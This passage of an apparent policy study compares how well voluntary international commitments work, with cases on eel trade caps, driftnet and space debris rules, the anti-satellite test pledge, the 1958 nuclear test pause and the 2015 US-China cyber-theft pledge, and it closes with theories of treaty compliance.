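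Japan lobbied hard against the proposal. *The Truth Behind the Claim That “Japanese Eel Populations Are Increasing”* describes officials raising it at a summit with African governments and a meeting of Southeast Asian agriculture ministers. Its author, Sanada, favours stronger protection and disputes Japan's claim that the stock has been recovering since 1990. The study behind that claim measured eel numbers in two large lakes by dividing the eel catch by the total fishing days there, although eels made up only 0.4% of the lakes' production. A rival study found declines at seven of eight sites and estimated that eel numbers had fallen by 79 to 99.9% over 24 years. An FAO expert panel nevertheless accepted the first study and concluded that the Japanese eel did not meet the biological criteria for listing.

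Governments rejected the proposal on 27 November 2025 by 100 votes to 35, with 8 abstentions, in a secret ballot that Japan had requested (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Daily report for 27 November 2025*). They did adopt a separate advisory resolution on eels. It extends recommendations on enforcement and reporting beyond the European eel, and governments rejected Japan's more substantial amendments to it, according to the Sustainable Eel Group's *Accelerating the Eel's recovery*.

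After the vote, in June 2026, the four members kept the same caps for two more seasons and agreed to work together against trade restrictions they considered unreasonable. Japan also said it would be necessary to consider revising the cap because the stock was recovering, and nobody objected, according to Jiji Press' *Japan, 3 Neighbors Agree to Cooperate against Eel Export Curbs* (2026). A similar listing proposal may return, so the members still have a reason to keep a cap in place. By Hagiwara's account, the members also foresaw a legally binding framework in their 2014 statement, but in 2026 they were still promising to "consider" one.

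### Why the driftnet ban achieved more

Driftnetting is hard to hide because the net is tens of kilometres long and floats near the surface with a ship close by. Under a complete ban, a single sighting by a patrol is enough to establish a violation. An eel cap is harder to check because an inspector has to know how many eels thousands of farms have received over a whole season. Traders can also move glass eels, which number about five million to the tonne, through a third port and mix them with similar species. Penalties need to be larger when violations are hard to detect, but the members of the eel arrangement had not agreed on any penalties.

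The driftnet ban was stricter than the eel cap, since boats had to abandon the gear altogether, but their owners had other ways to fish. In 1985 NOAA, the US ocean agency, listed driftnetting as one of several distant-water fisheries of the Asian fleets, alongside squid jigging, longlining and trawling. Eel farmers have no substitute for wild young eels, known as glass eels. The cap restricts them only when glass eels are abundant, which is when breaking it would be most profitable.

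The United States could also carry out its threat alone, by closing its own ports and market, whereas the EU needed the votes of other governments to list the eel, and Japan could lobby them. Even the American threat does not always work. The US government still names countries under a driftnet-era law, now for illegal fishing in general, and then consults them for two years. Of the seven countries it named in 2023, four took corrective action and China, Mexico and Grenada did not, according to Oceana's *NOAA's Report Outlines Progress in Fight Against IUU Fishing*.

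## Space debris guidelines: voluntary rules with public measurement

A satellite is even easier to watch than a driftnet because it moves on a predictable path and trackers in several countries can follow it for as long as it stays in orbit. Space agencies agreed on voluntary rules against orbital debris in 2002, and outsiders can measure how well operators comply with most of them without relying on the operators' own reports.

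### Why useful orbits are a commons

Satellites crowd into a few regions, including low Earth orbit, up to an altitude of 2,000 kilometres, and geostationary orbit, at 35,786 kilometres. A satellite in geostationary orbit circles as fast as the Earth turns, so it stays above the same point on the equator. Anyone who can pay for a launch can use these regions, and every dead satellite or spent rocket stage left there makes them more dangerous for other users. A paper from UNOOSA (2011), the UN's space office, called outer space a "commons" for which all users had to take responsibility.

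Debris is any human-made object in orbit that no longer works, from a fragment to a whole satellite. In low orbit it travels at about 7 kilometres per second or more, so a collision can shatter both objects into thousands of pieces. Doubling the number of objects at similar heights roughly quadruples the expected collisions, because 1,000 objects form about 500,000 pairs that could collide and 2,000 form about 2 million. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) credits Donald Kessler with warning in 1978 that collisions and explosions could start a chain reaction and make spaceflight too hazardous.

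Thin air slows objects in the lowest orbits and eventually brings them down. Those below about 600 kilometres fall within 25 years, according to Orbital Radar's *25-Year Rule*, but higher ones can stay up for centuries. In geostationary orbit, there is no air to bring them down. An operator that abandons a satellite saves fuel immediately, but other operators bear most of the risk for decades.

### What the agencies and the UN agreed

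The Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee (IADC) brings together 13 space agencies, including those of the United States, Russia, China, India and Japan. They adopted their guidelines by consensus in October 2002, according to UNOOSA, and have revised them four times. The current version, IADC (2025), covers four areas: debris released during normal operations, break-ups, disposal at the end of a mission, and collisions. It also has a new section on constellations, large groups of satellites that work together. On break-ups and disposal, its main recommendations are:

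- To prevent break-ups, operators should empty fuel tanks, vent pressure vessels and stop charging batteries at the end of a mission, because leftover energy can cause an explosion. They should also avoid destroying satellites on purpose.
- Operators should steer objects in low orbit straight into the atmosphere, or leave them where they will fall within 25 years at most. At least 90% of these disposals should succeed, with a goal of 99%.
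- Operators should move old geostationary satellites up and out of the way, to an orbit that stays outside the protected zone for at least 100 years.

The guidelines include a formula for the last of these. The minimum rise in kilometres is 235 + (1,000 × *C* × *A*/*m*). The 235 consists of 200 kilometres to leave the zone and 35 to allow for the orbit dropping later, mostly because of the gravity of the Sun and Moon. *C* measures how strongly sunlight pushes on the satellite, and *A*/*m* is its area in square metres per kilogram. With *C* at 1.5 and *A*/*m* at 0.02, the minimum rise is 265 kilometres.

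The UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) based its seven guidelines of 2007 on the IADC's. The *Space Debris Mitigation Guidelines* state that they are "not legally binding under international law". They advise operators to avoid a "long-term presence" in low orbit, but omit the 25-year limit and the geostationary formula. COPUOS wanted qualitative guidelines that more countries would accept. An operator that left a rocket stage in low orbit for 40 years would clearly break the IADC's guideline but could argue that it had followed the UN's.

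### Compliance in low and geostationary orbit

ESA judges compliance from tracking data rather than by asking operators, partly because some might not answer. The data come chiefly from the US military and from a Russian company and research institute. Once a satellite has gone a full calendar year without manoeuvring, ESA treats its mission as over and calculates how long it will take to fall. Because of this wait, the results for satellites in low orbit stop at 2024.

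This is verification in the full sense, but it has gaps. Trackers cannot tell whether an operator has emptied the tanks, so outsiders cannot check one of the main measures against explosions. ESA estimates when satellites without engines ended their missions, and its forecasts of when objects will fall depend on the Sun's activity. ESA's report also leaves out who owns each object, so, like FAO's summaries of fisheries questionnaires, it does not embarrass anyone in particular, although here outsiders can get the underlying orbital data.

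The ranges below run from the worst year to the best over roughly the last decade. They exclude objects whose orbits were already low enough to meet the guidelines without any action by the operator. Rocket bodies are the stages that reach orbit along with a satellite.

| Objects at the end of their mission | Tried to comply | Succeeded | Would meet a 5-year limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites in low orbit | 20–85% | 5–85% | 5–65% |
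| Rocket bodies in low orbit | 50–95% | 45–90% | 30–80% |
| Geostationary satellites | 85–100% | 70–90% | not applicable |

Success rates in low orbit have risen, though the rate for rocket bodies is levelling off. Over the decade, the share of rocket bodies that operators steered into the atmosphere grew from 10% to over 65%. Geostationary operators have also improved, despite notable setbacks in 2015 and 2022.

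### How the headline rate depends on the count

The compliance rate can depend heavily on whether satellites are measured by number or by mass. If nine 5-kilogram satellites fall out of orbit on time and one 2,000-kilogram satellite does not, compliance is 90% by number but 2% by mass. ESA put compliance by mass for satellites in low orbit at 40 to 90% over the last decade. Its 2023 report gave a range of 40 to 70%, according to Kratos' *Payloads Clearance in Low Earth Orbit*.

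The next table covers satellites in low orbit whose missions ended in 2020 or later. The middle three columns show how they met the 25-year limit.

| Mass | Already low enough, no action | Already low enough, removed anyway | Lowered from too high, or steered into re-entry | Total within 25 years | Total within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 kg | 99.0% | 0.1% | 0% | 99% | 92% |
| 10–100 kg | 86.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 88% | 67% |
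| 100–1,000 kg | 40.0% | 51.0% | 1.0% | 92% | 88% |
| Over 1,000 kg | 37% | 4% | 15% | 57% | 40% |

Large commercial constellations dominate the third row. Compliance is 92%, or 87% if we leave out the satellites that were low enough and did nothing, as ESA does in its figures for successful attempts. But of every 100 satellites in this row, only 8.7 are known to have operated in orbits that were too high, and only 0.7 of those 8.7 got low enough, a success rate of 8%. Even if every satellite steered into re-entry had also started too high, the rate would be 11%. For its forecasts, ESA assumes that 15% of satellites outside constellations are disposed of successfully, compared with 70% of rocket bodies.

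Constellation operators that brought down satellites already within the limit still shortened the time in which those satellites could hit something. But a single company can shift the global compliance rate. ESA's figures for successful disposals jumped when one telecommunications operator removed its old constellation in 2018 and 2019.

ESA has also changed how it measures compliance. Until the fourth edition of its report, it counted moving a satellite above low orbit as a positive step. It no longer does, so rates from different editions are not strictly comparable.

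### Why operators comply

Geostationary operators have done better at disposal than most operators in the upper part of low Earth orbit, partly because they need less fuel for it. By standard orbital mechanics, raising a geostationary satellite by 265 kilometres requires a change in speed of about 10 metres per second, while steering a satellite from 800 kilometres into the atmosphere requires about 200. Any fuel kept for disposal could otherwise have extended the mission, and a satellite built without engines cannot perform either manoeuvre.

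Constellation operators have more to gain from clean orbits. A company with thousands of satellites at one altitude would suffer many of the collisions that its own debris caused. The IADC notes that many of these operators limit the time that dead satellites spend in orbit to weeks or months. They may also choose low orbits for commercial reasons, such as a shorter signal delay. Nearly 90% of constellation satellites operate in orbits that meet the 25-year limit naturally, so for those satellites the guideline may have had no depth, like Japan's first tuna quotas.

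Governments have also turned the guidelines into licence conditions. Secure World Foundation's *Socialization and Implementation of the UN COPUOS Space Sustainability Guidelines* (2018) describes how several countries wrote parts of the 2007 guidelines into national law. UNOOSA's *Space Debris Compendium* (2025) lists the measures of countries as different as Tunisia, Thailand and the United States. Licence conditions can affect many operators because few countries can launch satellites, and an operator without a licence may lose its launch or access to its market.

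The US Federal Communications Commission, which licenses commercial satellites, went further than the guidelines. In September 2022 it cut the limit for satellites in low orbit from 25 years to five, with effect from September 2024. Foreign operators must also comply if they serve American customers or use American ground stations, according to Orbital Radar's *Space Policy & Regulation*. ESA adopted a five-year limit for its own projects in 2023. The IADC, whose members decide by consensus, kept the 25-year maximum in its 2025 revision.

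The American rule took effect only months before ESA's satellite data end, so it is too early to see what it has achieved. Some operators may have adjusted after 2022 in anticipation, but compliance was already rising, and ESA does not break its results down by licensing country. The tracking data show that behaviour improved, but not how much of the improvement came from licences, public measurement or the move to lower orbits.

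### Why debris can grow even when compliance is high

The danger depends on how many objects stay in orbit, so it can grow even as the compliance rate rises. If 100 satellites a year need removal, a 50% success rate leaves 50 in orbit, while a 90% success rate with 4,000 satellites leaves 400. Operators launched more than 4,000 satellites in 2025, although many went to orbits low enough that they will come down on their own.

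The guidelines also do little about objects already in orbit. ESA calculates a risk index for each object by multiplying its chance of a catastrophic collision by the damage the fragments would do to working satellites. Objects that no longer work account for 96% of the total risk in low orbit, and spent rocket bodies alone account for 65%. Most objects that no longer work cannot change course, so they can collide and create more debris even if every new operator complies.

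Accidental break-ups add more debris. There have been almost ten a year over the past two decades, partly because some designs have known faults. In most cases the fragments fall fairly quickly, but in about 1.5 break-ups a year, at least half the debris stays in orbit for more than ten years. In 2024 break-ups added over 3,000 catalogued fragments.

ESA's 200-year simulations suggest that debris in low orbit would probably grow even if launches stopped. If current trends continue, the total risk would reach four times ESA's benchmark for a sustainable environment, which assumes 2014 launch traffic and 90% of disposals meeting the 25-year limit. ESA acknowledges that any such target is subjective. It also thinks disposal success rates will have to approach 100%. Orbits might have become even worse without the guidelines, but ESA does not simulate that case.

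### The pledge on anti-satellite tests

Both sets of guidelines already discouraged governments from destroying satellites in ways that leave long-lived debris when Russia blew up Cosmos 1408, a dead Soviet satellite, in November 2021. Russia used a direct-ascent missile, which is launched from the ground, a ship or an aircraft to hit a satellite passing overhead. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) counts 16 destructive anti-satellite tests since 1968, which created more than 6,300 pieces of debris. China's test in January 2007 produced over 3,500 trackable pieces, and more than 2,500 were still in orbit 18 years later, according to Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*.

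In April 2022 the United States became the first country to promise not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. Carnegie Endowment (2022) pointed out that no international legal framework prohibited such tests. The promise is narrow because a government can keep it while owning these missiles, testing them without hitting anything, or developing other anti-satellite weapons.

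In May 2022, Canada joined the US pledge not to conduct destructive anti-satellite tests, followed by New Zealand in July, Japan and Germany in September, and the UK and South Korea in October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). Australia, France and Switzerland joined before the end of the year. *3 more countries pledge not to conduct destructive anti-satellite tests* (2023) adds the Netherlands, Austria and Italy. By about 2025, 37 countries had joined the United States.

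In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to encourage all states to refrain from such tests. China and Russia voted against and India abstained, as SpaceNews (2023) reported. At least 117 of the governments that voted in favour had not made the promise themselves by about 2025.

Only the United States, Russia (including the Soviet Union), China and India have destroyed satellites in such tests, and the last three stayed out of the pledge. The 37 members other than the United States therefore promised not to do something they had never done. The United States may not have given up much either, since the Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* argues that these tests bring little advantage. The pledge also followed an older dispute between military rivals, in which Russia and China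 proposed a treaty on space weapons and the United States opposed it. According to the Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral*, the United States and its allies then turned from classifying weapons to judging behaviour.

A government could hardly break this pledge in secret, because a destroyed satellite leaves a cloud of fragments that several countries can track. ESA's breakdown of causes implies two deliberate break-ups among about 90 in the ten years to the end of 2025. India's test in 2019 and Russia's in 2021 would account for both, so apparently no country, whether or not it had made the pledge, destroyed a satellite between April 2022 and the end of 2025. This is weak evidence that the pledge restrained anyone. The 16 earlier tests averaged about one every 3.4 years, and if tests occurred at random at that rate, a gap that long would have a one-in-three chance of happening without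 any pledge.

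## The nuclear test pause of 1958 and the cyber-theft pledge of 2015

A country cannot hide the fragments of a satellite it destroys or the fallout from a nuclear bomb it sets off in the open air. Underground tests are harder to detect, and a government's theft of trade secrets through computer networks is even harder to prove. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 without a treaty, and the pause lasted almost three years. In 2015 the United States and China promised not to steal commercial secrets online. American officials said in 2018 that China had broken that promise, which China denied.

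### What the Geneva experts could detect

Scientists from Western and Soviet-bloc countries met in Geneva in July and August 1958 to work out how governments could police a test ban. An explosion in the air sends out pressure waves and leaves radioactive debris that aircraft can collect, so the scientists expected to detect even small ones. An explosion deep underground may release no debris, and its seismometer record looks much like that of a small earthquake.

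The experts proposed up to 170 monitoring posts on land and about ten ships. They thought this network could recognise about nine in ten of the earthquakes that were as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion (5,000 tonnes of TNT). That would leave 20 to 100 unexplained events on land each year, and inspectors would have to visit the sites to rule out a test.

These estimates relied mainly on a single underground test. More American tests in October 1958 produced weaker signals than expected, so the same network would leave many more events unexplained. American physicists also calculated that exploding a bomb inside a large cavity, a method known as decoupling, would shake the ground far less. In a 1966 experiment in a Mississippi salt dome, a cavity weakened the signal by a factor of about 70. With that reduction, a 5-kiloton test would look like an explosion of about 70 tonnes.

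The two sides disagreed about inspections. In February 1959 John McCone, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, wrote that the United States should not agree to stop tests it could not reliably detect, according to the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, a list of documents from the period. Soviet negotiators suspected that inspectors would be spies and wanted a veto over their visits.

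### Three separate promises

The three governments never signed a joint text. On 22 August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for one year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed its own. He explained in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* that a suspension was not in itself disarmament but would be significant if it led to limits on weapons material and other steps.

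Talks opened on 31 October. A week later, Eisenhower complained in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that the Soviet Union was still testing. It had therefore not met his condition, but the United States and Britain kept to their pauses anyway, and the Soviet Union set off no more bombs after 3 November.

In August 1959 the United States extended its pause to 31 December because the talks needed more time. Britain did the same, and the Soviet Union said it would not test until another country did, according to Time.

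The American promise then lapsed. On 29 December Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, said that the United States was "free to resume" testing but would announce any resumption in advance. From the new year, the United States promised only this notice, which was still more than the Soviet Union had offered in the past. Eisenhower's *Statement by the President Concerning Resumption of Nuclear Tests by the U.S.S.R.* records that in 1956 Lewis Strauss, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, complained that Moscow never gave notice of its tests.

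Some American politicians wanted to use the freedom to test that Eisenhower had kept. Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, argued in late 1959 that the country must not fall behind and might test underground, according to Time's *The Atom*. But neither the United States nor Britain tested for another 20 months.

Eisenhower had also said that "laboratory-type experimentation" would continue. Scientists at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, used this freedom to set off chain reactions that released less energy than half a pound of TNT. The government did not count these as weapons tests. The reactions were far too small for the Soviet Union to detect, so it could not have known whether the scientists were keeping them that small.

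France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in the Algerian desert in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Scores Truman on Testing* (1959) had argued that only a universal ban could stop more countries from developing nuclear weapons, and had named France as the next in line.

If France counted as "somebody else", the Soviet Union was already free to test. Soviet diplomats argued that a NATO member was testing for the benefit of the whole alliance. However, the Soviet Union kept its pause for 18 months after the first French test and ended it during the Berlin crisis, so the French tests may have been more a justification than a cause.

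### Preparing in secret to end a pause

The Soviet government announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing, and it set off the first bomb on 1 September. Over the next two months it exploded dozens more, including the largest in history, at about 50 megatons. Designing, building and instrumenting such a series takes months, so much of the work must have been done while Soviet diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the 50-megaton bomb, later wrote that Nikita Khrushchev had told the weapons scientists in July of his decision to resume testing.

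The United States detected the first explosion immediately but could not respond in kind. It carried out a small underground test two weeks later and did not resume atmospheric testing until late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union did.

In the ten-state fishing game, a state gains more by breaking a limit if the others are slow to notice. The Soviet resumption of nuclear testing shows that the time other states need to respond also matters, because a government that prepares in secret can break a promise openly and still gain a lead of several months.

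A side that pauses in good faith also loses some of its ability to start again. President Kennedy told Americans in March 1962 that the country could not stay ready to test during another pause. He said leading scientists would not keep preparing for an experiment that might never happen, and large laboratories could not remain on standby indefinitely.

The United States had made plans of its own during the pause. *Letter From McElroy to Eisenhower* (McElroy, 1959), a secret letter from the defence secretary to the president, is archived under the description "Plans to resume testing". None of the three governments had promised not to prepare for tests. To an outsider, preparing to answer the other side's tests would look much like preparing to test first.

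### A treaty without inspectors

Inspections remained the main obstacle to a complete ban. By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering two or three a year on its territory, while the United States wanted at least seven. That summer the two governments and Britain settled for a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. In 1959 Khrushchev had turned down a similar American proposal to ban atmospheric tests.

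Each government could check compliance with the treaty using its own aircraft, underwater microphones and, soon afterwards, satellites. Underground tests remained legal as long as their radioactive debris stayed within the country that conducted them. The treaty also required three months' notice of withdrawal, whereas the Soviet Union had given a day or two in 1961.

The treaty did not ban preparation for tests, and America's military chiefs supported it on the condition that the country stayed ready to resume atmospheric testing. Kennedy had said a year earlier that staying ready was impractical. If both sides are ready to test, neither can gain much by going first, but each has to pay for staff and equipment that it hopes not to use.

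The three original parties never tested in the air again, although some underground tests leaked debris across borders. The treaty did less to slow the arms race. All the nuclear-weapon states went on testing underground to develop new weapons, according to *30 years later* (2026), an article from IPPNW, an international doctors' movement. France and China stayed outside the treaty and kept testing in the air, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

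### Testing pauses in 2026

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans nuclear explosions everywhere, including underground, but it has never entered into force. It has 179 parties, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). But it cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. The current pause in testing is therefore largely voluntary, although signatories generally have a legal duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose before it takes effect.

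This pause has lasted much longer than the first. Countries have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945, but fewer than 12 of them in the past three decades. North Korea conducted the last known test in 2017.

The United States has a strong interest in keeping the pause because it carried out more than half of all tests and so has the most data. Experts cited by Losey (2025), in *Experts*, say that if the United States resumed testing, other countries would follow and could catch up. Russia has said it will test if the United States does, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

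President Trump nevertheless ordered the Department of War in October 2025 to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in the podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing the weapons and does so all the time, by many methods. Some people thought the order meant nuclear explosions, and others thought it meant missile launches. The government had still not said clearly which it meant by autumn 2026, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*.

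Trump accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny. In early 2026 his government alleged that China had set off a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. Data from the CTBT's monitoring network and other civilian seismometers are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). The treaty allows inspectors to look for evidence at the site only once it is in force.

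On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests from a distance (NNSA, 2026). The explosives were in a large cavity about 300 metres down, which weakened the seismic signal. American physicists had described this way of hiding a nuclear test by 1959. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) linked the experiment to the allegations against China.

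The Arms Control Association wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary checks at their old test sites until the CTBT takes effect. The association and other groups first proposed this in 2005, when some governments dismissed the idea as premature.

### What Obama and Xi promised

On 16 September 2015 President Obama called alleged Chinese theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. Nine days later he and President Xi Jinping announced their pledge in Washington. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015) says that neither government "will conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property". The pledge covers only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

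That condition leaves out most espionage. A government can still break into ministries, armies or arms manufacturers to learn about another country's defences. It can also take a company's designs if it does not intend to help its own companies compete. The pledge would not have covered the theft of millions of US government employees' personnel files, which the government had discovered in the months before the summit and which officials blamed on China.

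The promise probably required the United States to give up little, as did its later pledge on anti-satellite tests. In *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, Obama (2015) said that his government did not conduct economic espionage for commercial gain. China also denied doing so, but if the American accusations were true, it was promising to give up something valuable.

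The leaders described the pledge differently. Obama repeated the condition about commercial advantage. Xi, speaking through an interpreter, said simply that neither government would engage in or knowingly support online theft of intellectual property. Obama said Xi had also told him that he could not guarantee the behaviour of all 1.3 billion people in China.

The fact sheet uses the verbs "agree" and "will", which the State Department tells negotiators to avoid in non-binding texts. But Obama called the result a "common understanding", and it had no procedure for ratification or settling disputes. He said the United States would watch whether actions followed words, and he kept open the option of sanctions.

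The governments also agreed to set up a hotline and hold ministerial-level talks twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help with cyber investigations. Neither side assigned anyone to verify the promise on theft. The talks continued in some form under the next American president. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump's State Visit to China* lists a law enforcement and cybersecurity dialogue that met during 2017.

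### FireEye's count

The best-known evidence on compliance comes from FireEye, an American security company. Its 2016 report *Redline Drawn* covered 72 groups that the company believed were based in China or worked for Chinese interests. The report identified 262 successful break-ins to computer networks between early 2013 and mid-2016, of which 182 affected American organisations and 80 victims elsewhere. The data came from FireEye's investigations of break-ins, its monitoring service and its security products.

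The number of active break-ins fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). But the decline began more than a year before the pledge.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2013 | A security report accuses a Chinese army unit of stealing corporate secrets |
| April 2014 | FireEye's data show more than 70 active break-ins |
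| May 2014 | The United States charges five Chinese army officers |
| Mid-2014 | The decline begins |
| April 2015 | Obama authorises sanctions against hackers |
| September 2015 | News reports say that sanctions on China are likely; Obama and Xi announce the pledge |
| December 2015 | China reorganises its military cyber forces |
| May 2016 | FireEye's data show fewer than five active break-ins |

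Journalists interpreted the same figures differently. A Reuters story in Fortune, *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), reported that China appeared to be keeping its promise. The Diplomat's *Are Chinese Cyberattacks Against US Targets in Decline* (2016) argued that the pledge had had only a small effect. NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US* reported that an American official had told Reuters the government was not yet ready to say China was fully complying.

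The count has several limitations. FireEye saw mainly its own customers' networks. It also counted break-ins for any purpose, including the theft of military secrets, which the pledge allowed, so a fall in that kind of theft alone could lower the total. The figures for the most recent months may also be too low because, as the blog emptywheel noted, companies might later call FireEye in to investigate break-ins that had started months or years before. At one American software company, a group first broke in during December 2012 and was back in the network in early 2016.

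After the pledge, FireEye still found 13 China-based groups breaking into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. Its report describes ten sets of intrusions, but none in which FireEye reported seeing hackers finish copying a company's files. Some hackers installed hidden access for later use, and others collected files, apparently preparing to remove them. Two cases involved navigational technology, which has both military and commercial uses. FireEye acknowledged that it could not be sure how to classify this kind of spying without knowing how the thief used the data.

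### Why the break-ins fell

The timing fits the May 2014 charges best, since the decline began within weeks. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* covers the charges in an interview with John Carlin, who had led the Justice Department's campaign against economic espionage. The threat of sanctions came in 2015, too late to have started the decline, but it may explain why Xi was willing to make the pledge. FireEye's Kevin Mandia cited the threat as one of several causes. FireEye noticed a further drop just before Xi's visit, possibly because Chinese officials wanted to avoid bad publicity.

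Chinese politics may have mattered as much as American pressure. From 2012 Xi cracked down on officials and soldiers who used state resources for their own purposes, and FireEye expected this to curb unauthorised cyber operations. He also brought scattered military cyber units under central control. The largest reorganisation came at the end of 2015, too late to have started the decline. However, units could have changed their work earlier because they expected the reorganisation.

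Hackers may also have become better at hiding. If many did, FireEye's count would have fallen even if the thefts continued. One group replaced many of its tools after a report exposed them in late 2014, and some of the new ones were designed to avoid detection. Another stopped attacking American organisations but kept breaking into American servers, probably to use them in operations elsewhere. But FireEye saw no coordinated change of tactics, and one group kept attacking chemical companies with the same tools until June 2016.

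FireEye concluded that the pledge was part of a change that had been under way for years. The pledge may still have had an effect, since break-ins might have risen again without it, but the data are not enough to tell.

### The findings of 2018

In March 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that the Chinese government had conducted or supported intrusions into American companies' networks to steal trade secrets. In November the same office reported that China had not changed its behaviour. A month later the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with working for a hacking group, APT10, in association with China's Ministry of State Security. Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, said the thefts violated the 2015 promise. China denied the accusations.

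According to the charges, in about 2014 APT10 began breaking into firms that manage other companies' computer systems. It could then reach those companies' data through a supplier they trusted. Such a campaign is hard for any one victim to notice, which makes it more plausible that better concealment explains at least part of the decline. The men charged in 2014 were army officers, while those charged in 2018 worked with a civilian intelligence service, so some of the hacking may have moved from one part of the Chinese state to another.

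The American findings were not neutral. The Trade Representative's investigation was the legal basis for tariffs on Chinese goods, and no court has tried the Justice Department's charges. But the department's case included names, dates and methods, and several American allies publicly supported the accusation.

### Why the cyber pledge was harder to judge

The test pause lasted 34 months, from the last Soviet test of 1958 to the first of 1961. Nobody can say how long China kept the cyber pledge. The charges imply that APT10 was stealing commercial secrets throughout, in which case China never fully kept the pledge. But China may have largely complied for a year or two if the fall in break-ins reflects real restraint.

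The Soviet Union could not have hidden large atmospheric tests, so it gave some warning of them, although too little for the United States to prepare. A government that plans to steal secrets has no reason to give notice, so requiring advance notice, as the 1963 treaty did, would have achieved little against cyber theft.

Both promises had unclear terms, but this mattered less for the test pause. People could disagree about French bombs or tiny laboratory explosions, but a 50-megaton bomb was clearly a nuclear test. The cyber pledge was ambiguous even in typical cases, because it depended on why a government stole something. A theft from a Japanese or South Korean conglomerate, for example, could have a commercial or a military purpose. Many of these companies make both civilian and military products, according to an interview in The Cipher Brief's *Chinese Cyber Spies Target Asian Neighbors*.

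It was also easier to identify the culprit with nuclear tests. In 1961 only the Soviet Union could have exploded a bomb over Soviet territory. FireEye had to infer who was behind a break-in from clues such as working hours, language settings and shared tools, some of which a hacker can fake. It could not always tell a government unit from a contractor, a criminal or a patriotic volunteer, which mattered because the pledge covered only hacking that a government conducted or knowingly supported.

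The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground tests because the negotiators could not agree on how to check them. Obama and Xi also limited their 2015 pledge, but their limit depends on the purpose of the theft, which is the hardest part for an outsider to establish. The pledge covers only cyber-theft meant to give companies a commercial advantage.

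## What comparative studies and experiments say about compliance

A single case rarely shows why a government kept or broke a promise. When computer break-ins from China fell after mid-2014, American criminal charges, Chinese military reforms and better concealment could each explain part of the decline. Researchers have tried to separate such causes by comparing many agreements and by running laboratory experiments in which people face a similar choice. Most of the comparisons cover treaties, so they offer only indirect evidence about non-binding promises.

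### Two explanations for high compliance

International lawyers often quote Louis Henkin's remark that almost all nations keep almost all their obligations almost all of the time. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) pointed out that nobody had supplied evidence for it, and doubted that anyone could. A statistical test would have to weigh Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait against its unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. Chayes and Chayes treated a general tendency to comply as a working assumption and gave three reasons to find it plausible. Officials are short of time, so they follow an existing rule unless circumstances have clearly changed. Governments negotiate agreements to suit their own interests. They also feel obliged to obey treaties because treaties are law, and only this reason depends on legal force.

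If states usually mean to comply, most breaches must come from the "managerial" causes: unclear wording, a lack of capacity and slow change at home. A government can stop its own atmospheric nuclear tests by giving an order, but to cut sulphur dioxide it has to regulate power stations and cars, which takes laws, inspectors and money.

Unclear wording can also help a government that wants to cheat. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required certain radars to be on the edge of each country's territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from its border, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built one at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Chayes and Chayes themselves reported speculation that the earlier radars were a deliberate test of the limits.

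Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but argued that states may comply without any threat of penalties because they sign agreements that require little of them. They illustrated this with a school board member who counts the mistakes at concerts in two districts. The orchestras in her own district rehearse far less but make no more mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless, overlooking the possibility that her orchestras now play easier music.

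Chayes and Chayes cited a survey of two centuries of American foreign relations that found only 40 notable cases in which keeping a commitment had become seriously inconvenient. That fits their view that states seldom break promises on purpose, but it fits equally well with the view that states mostly make promises that are easy to keep.

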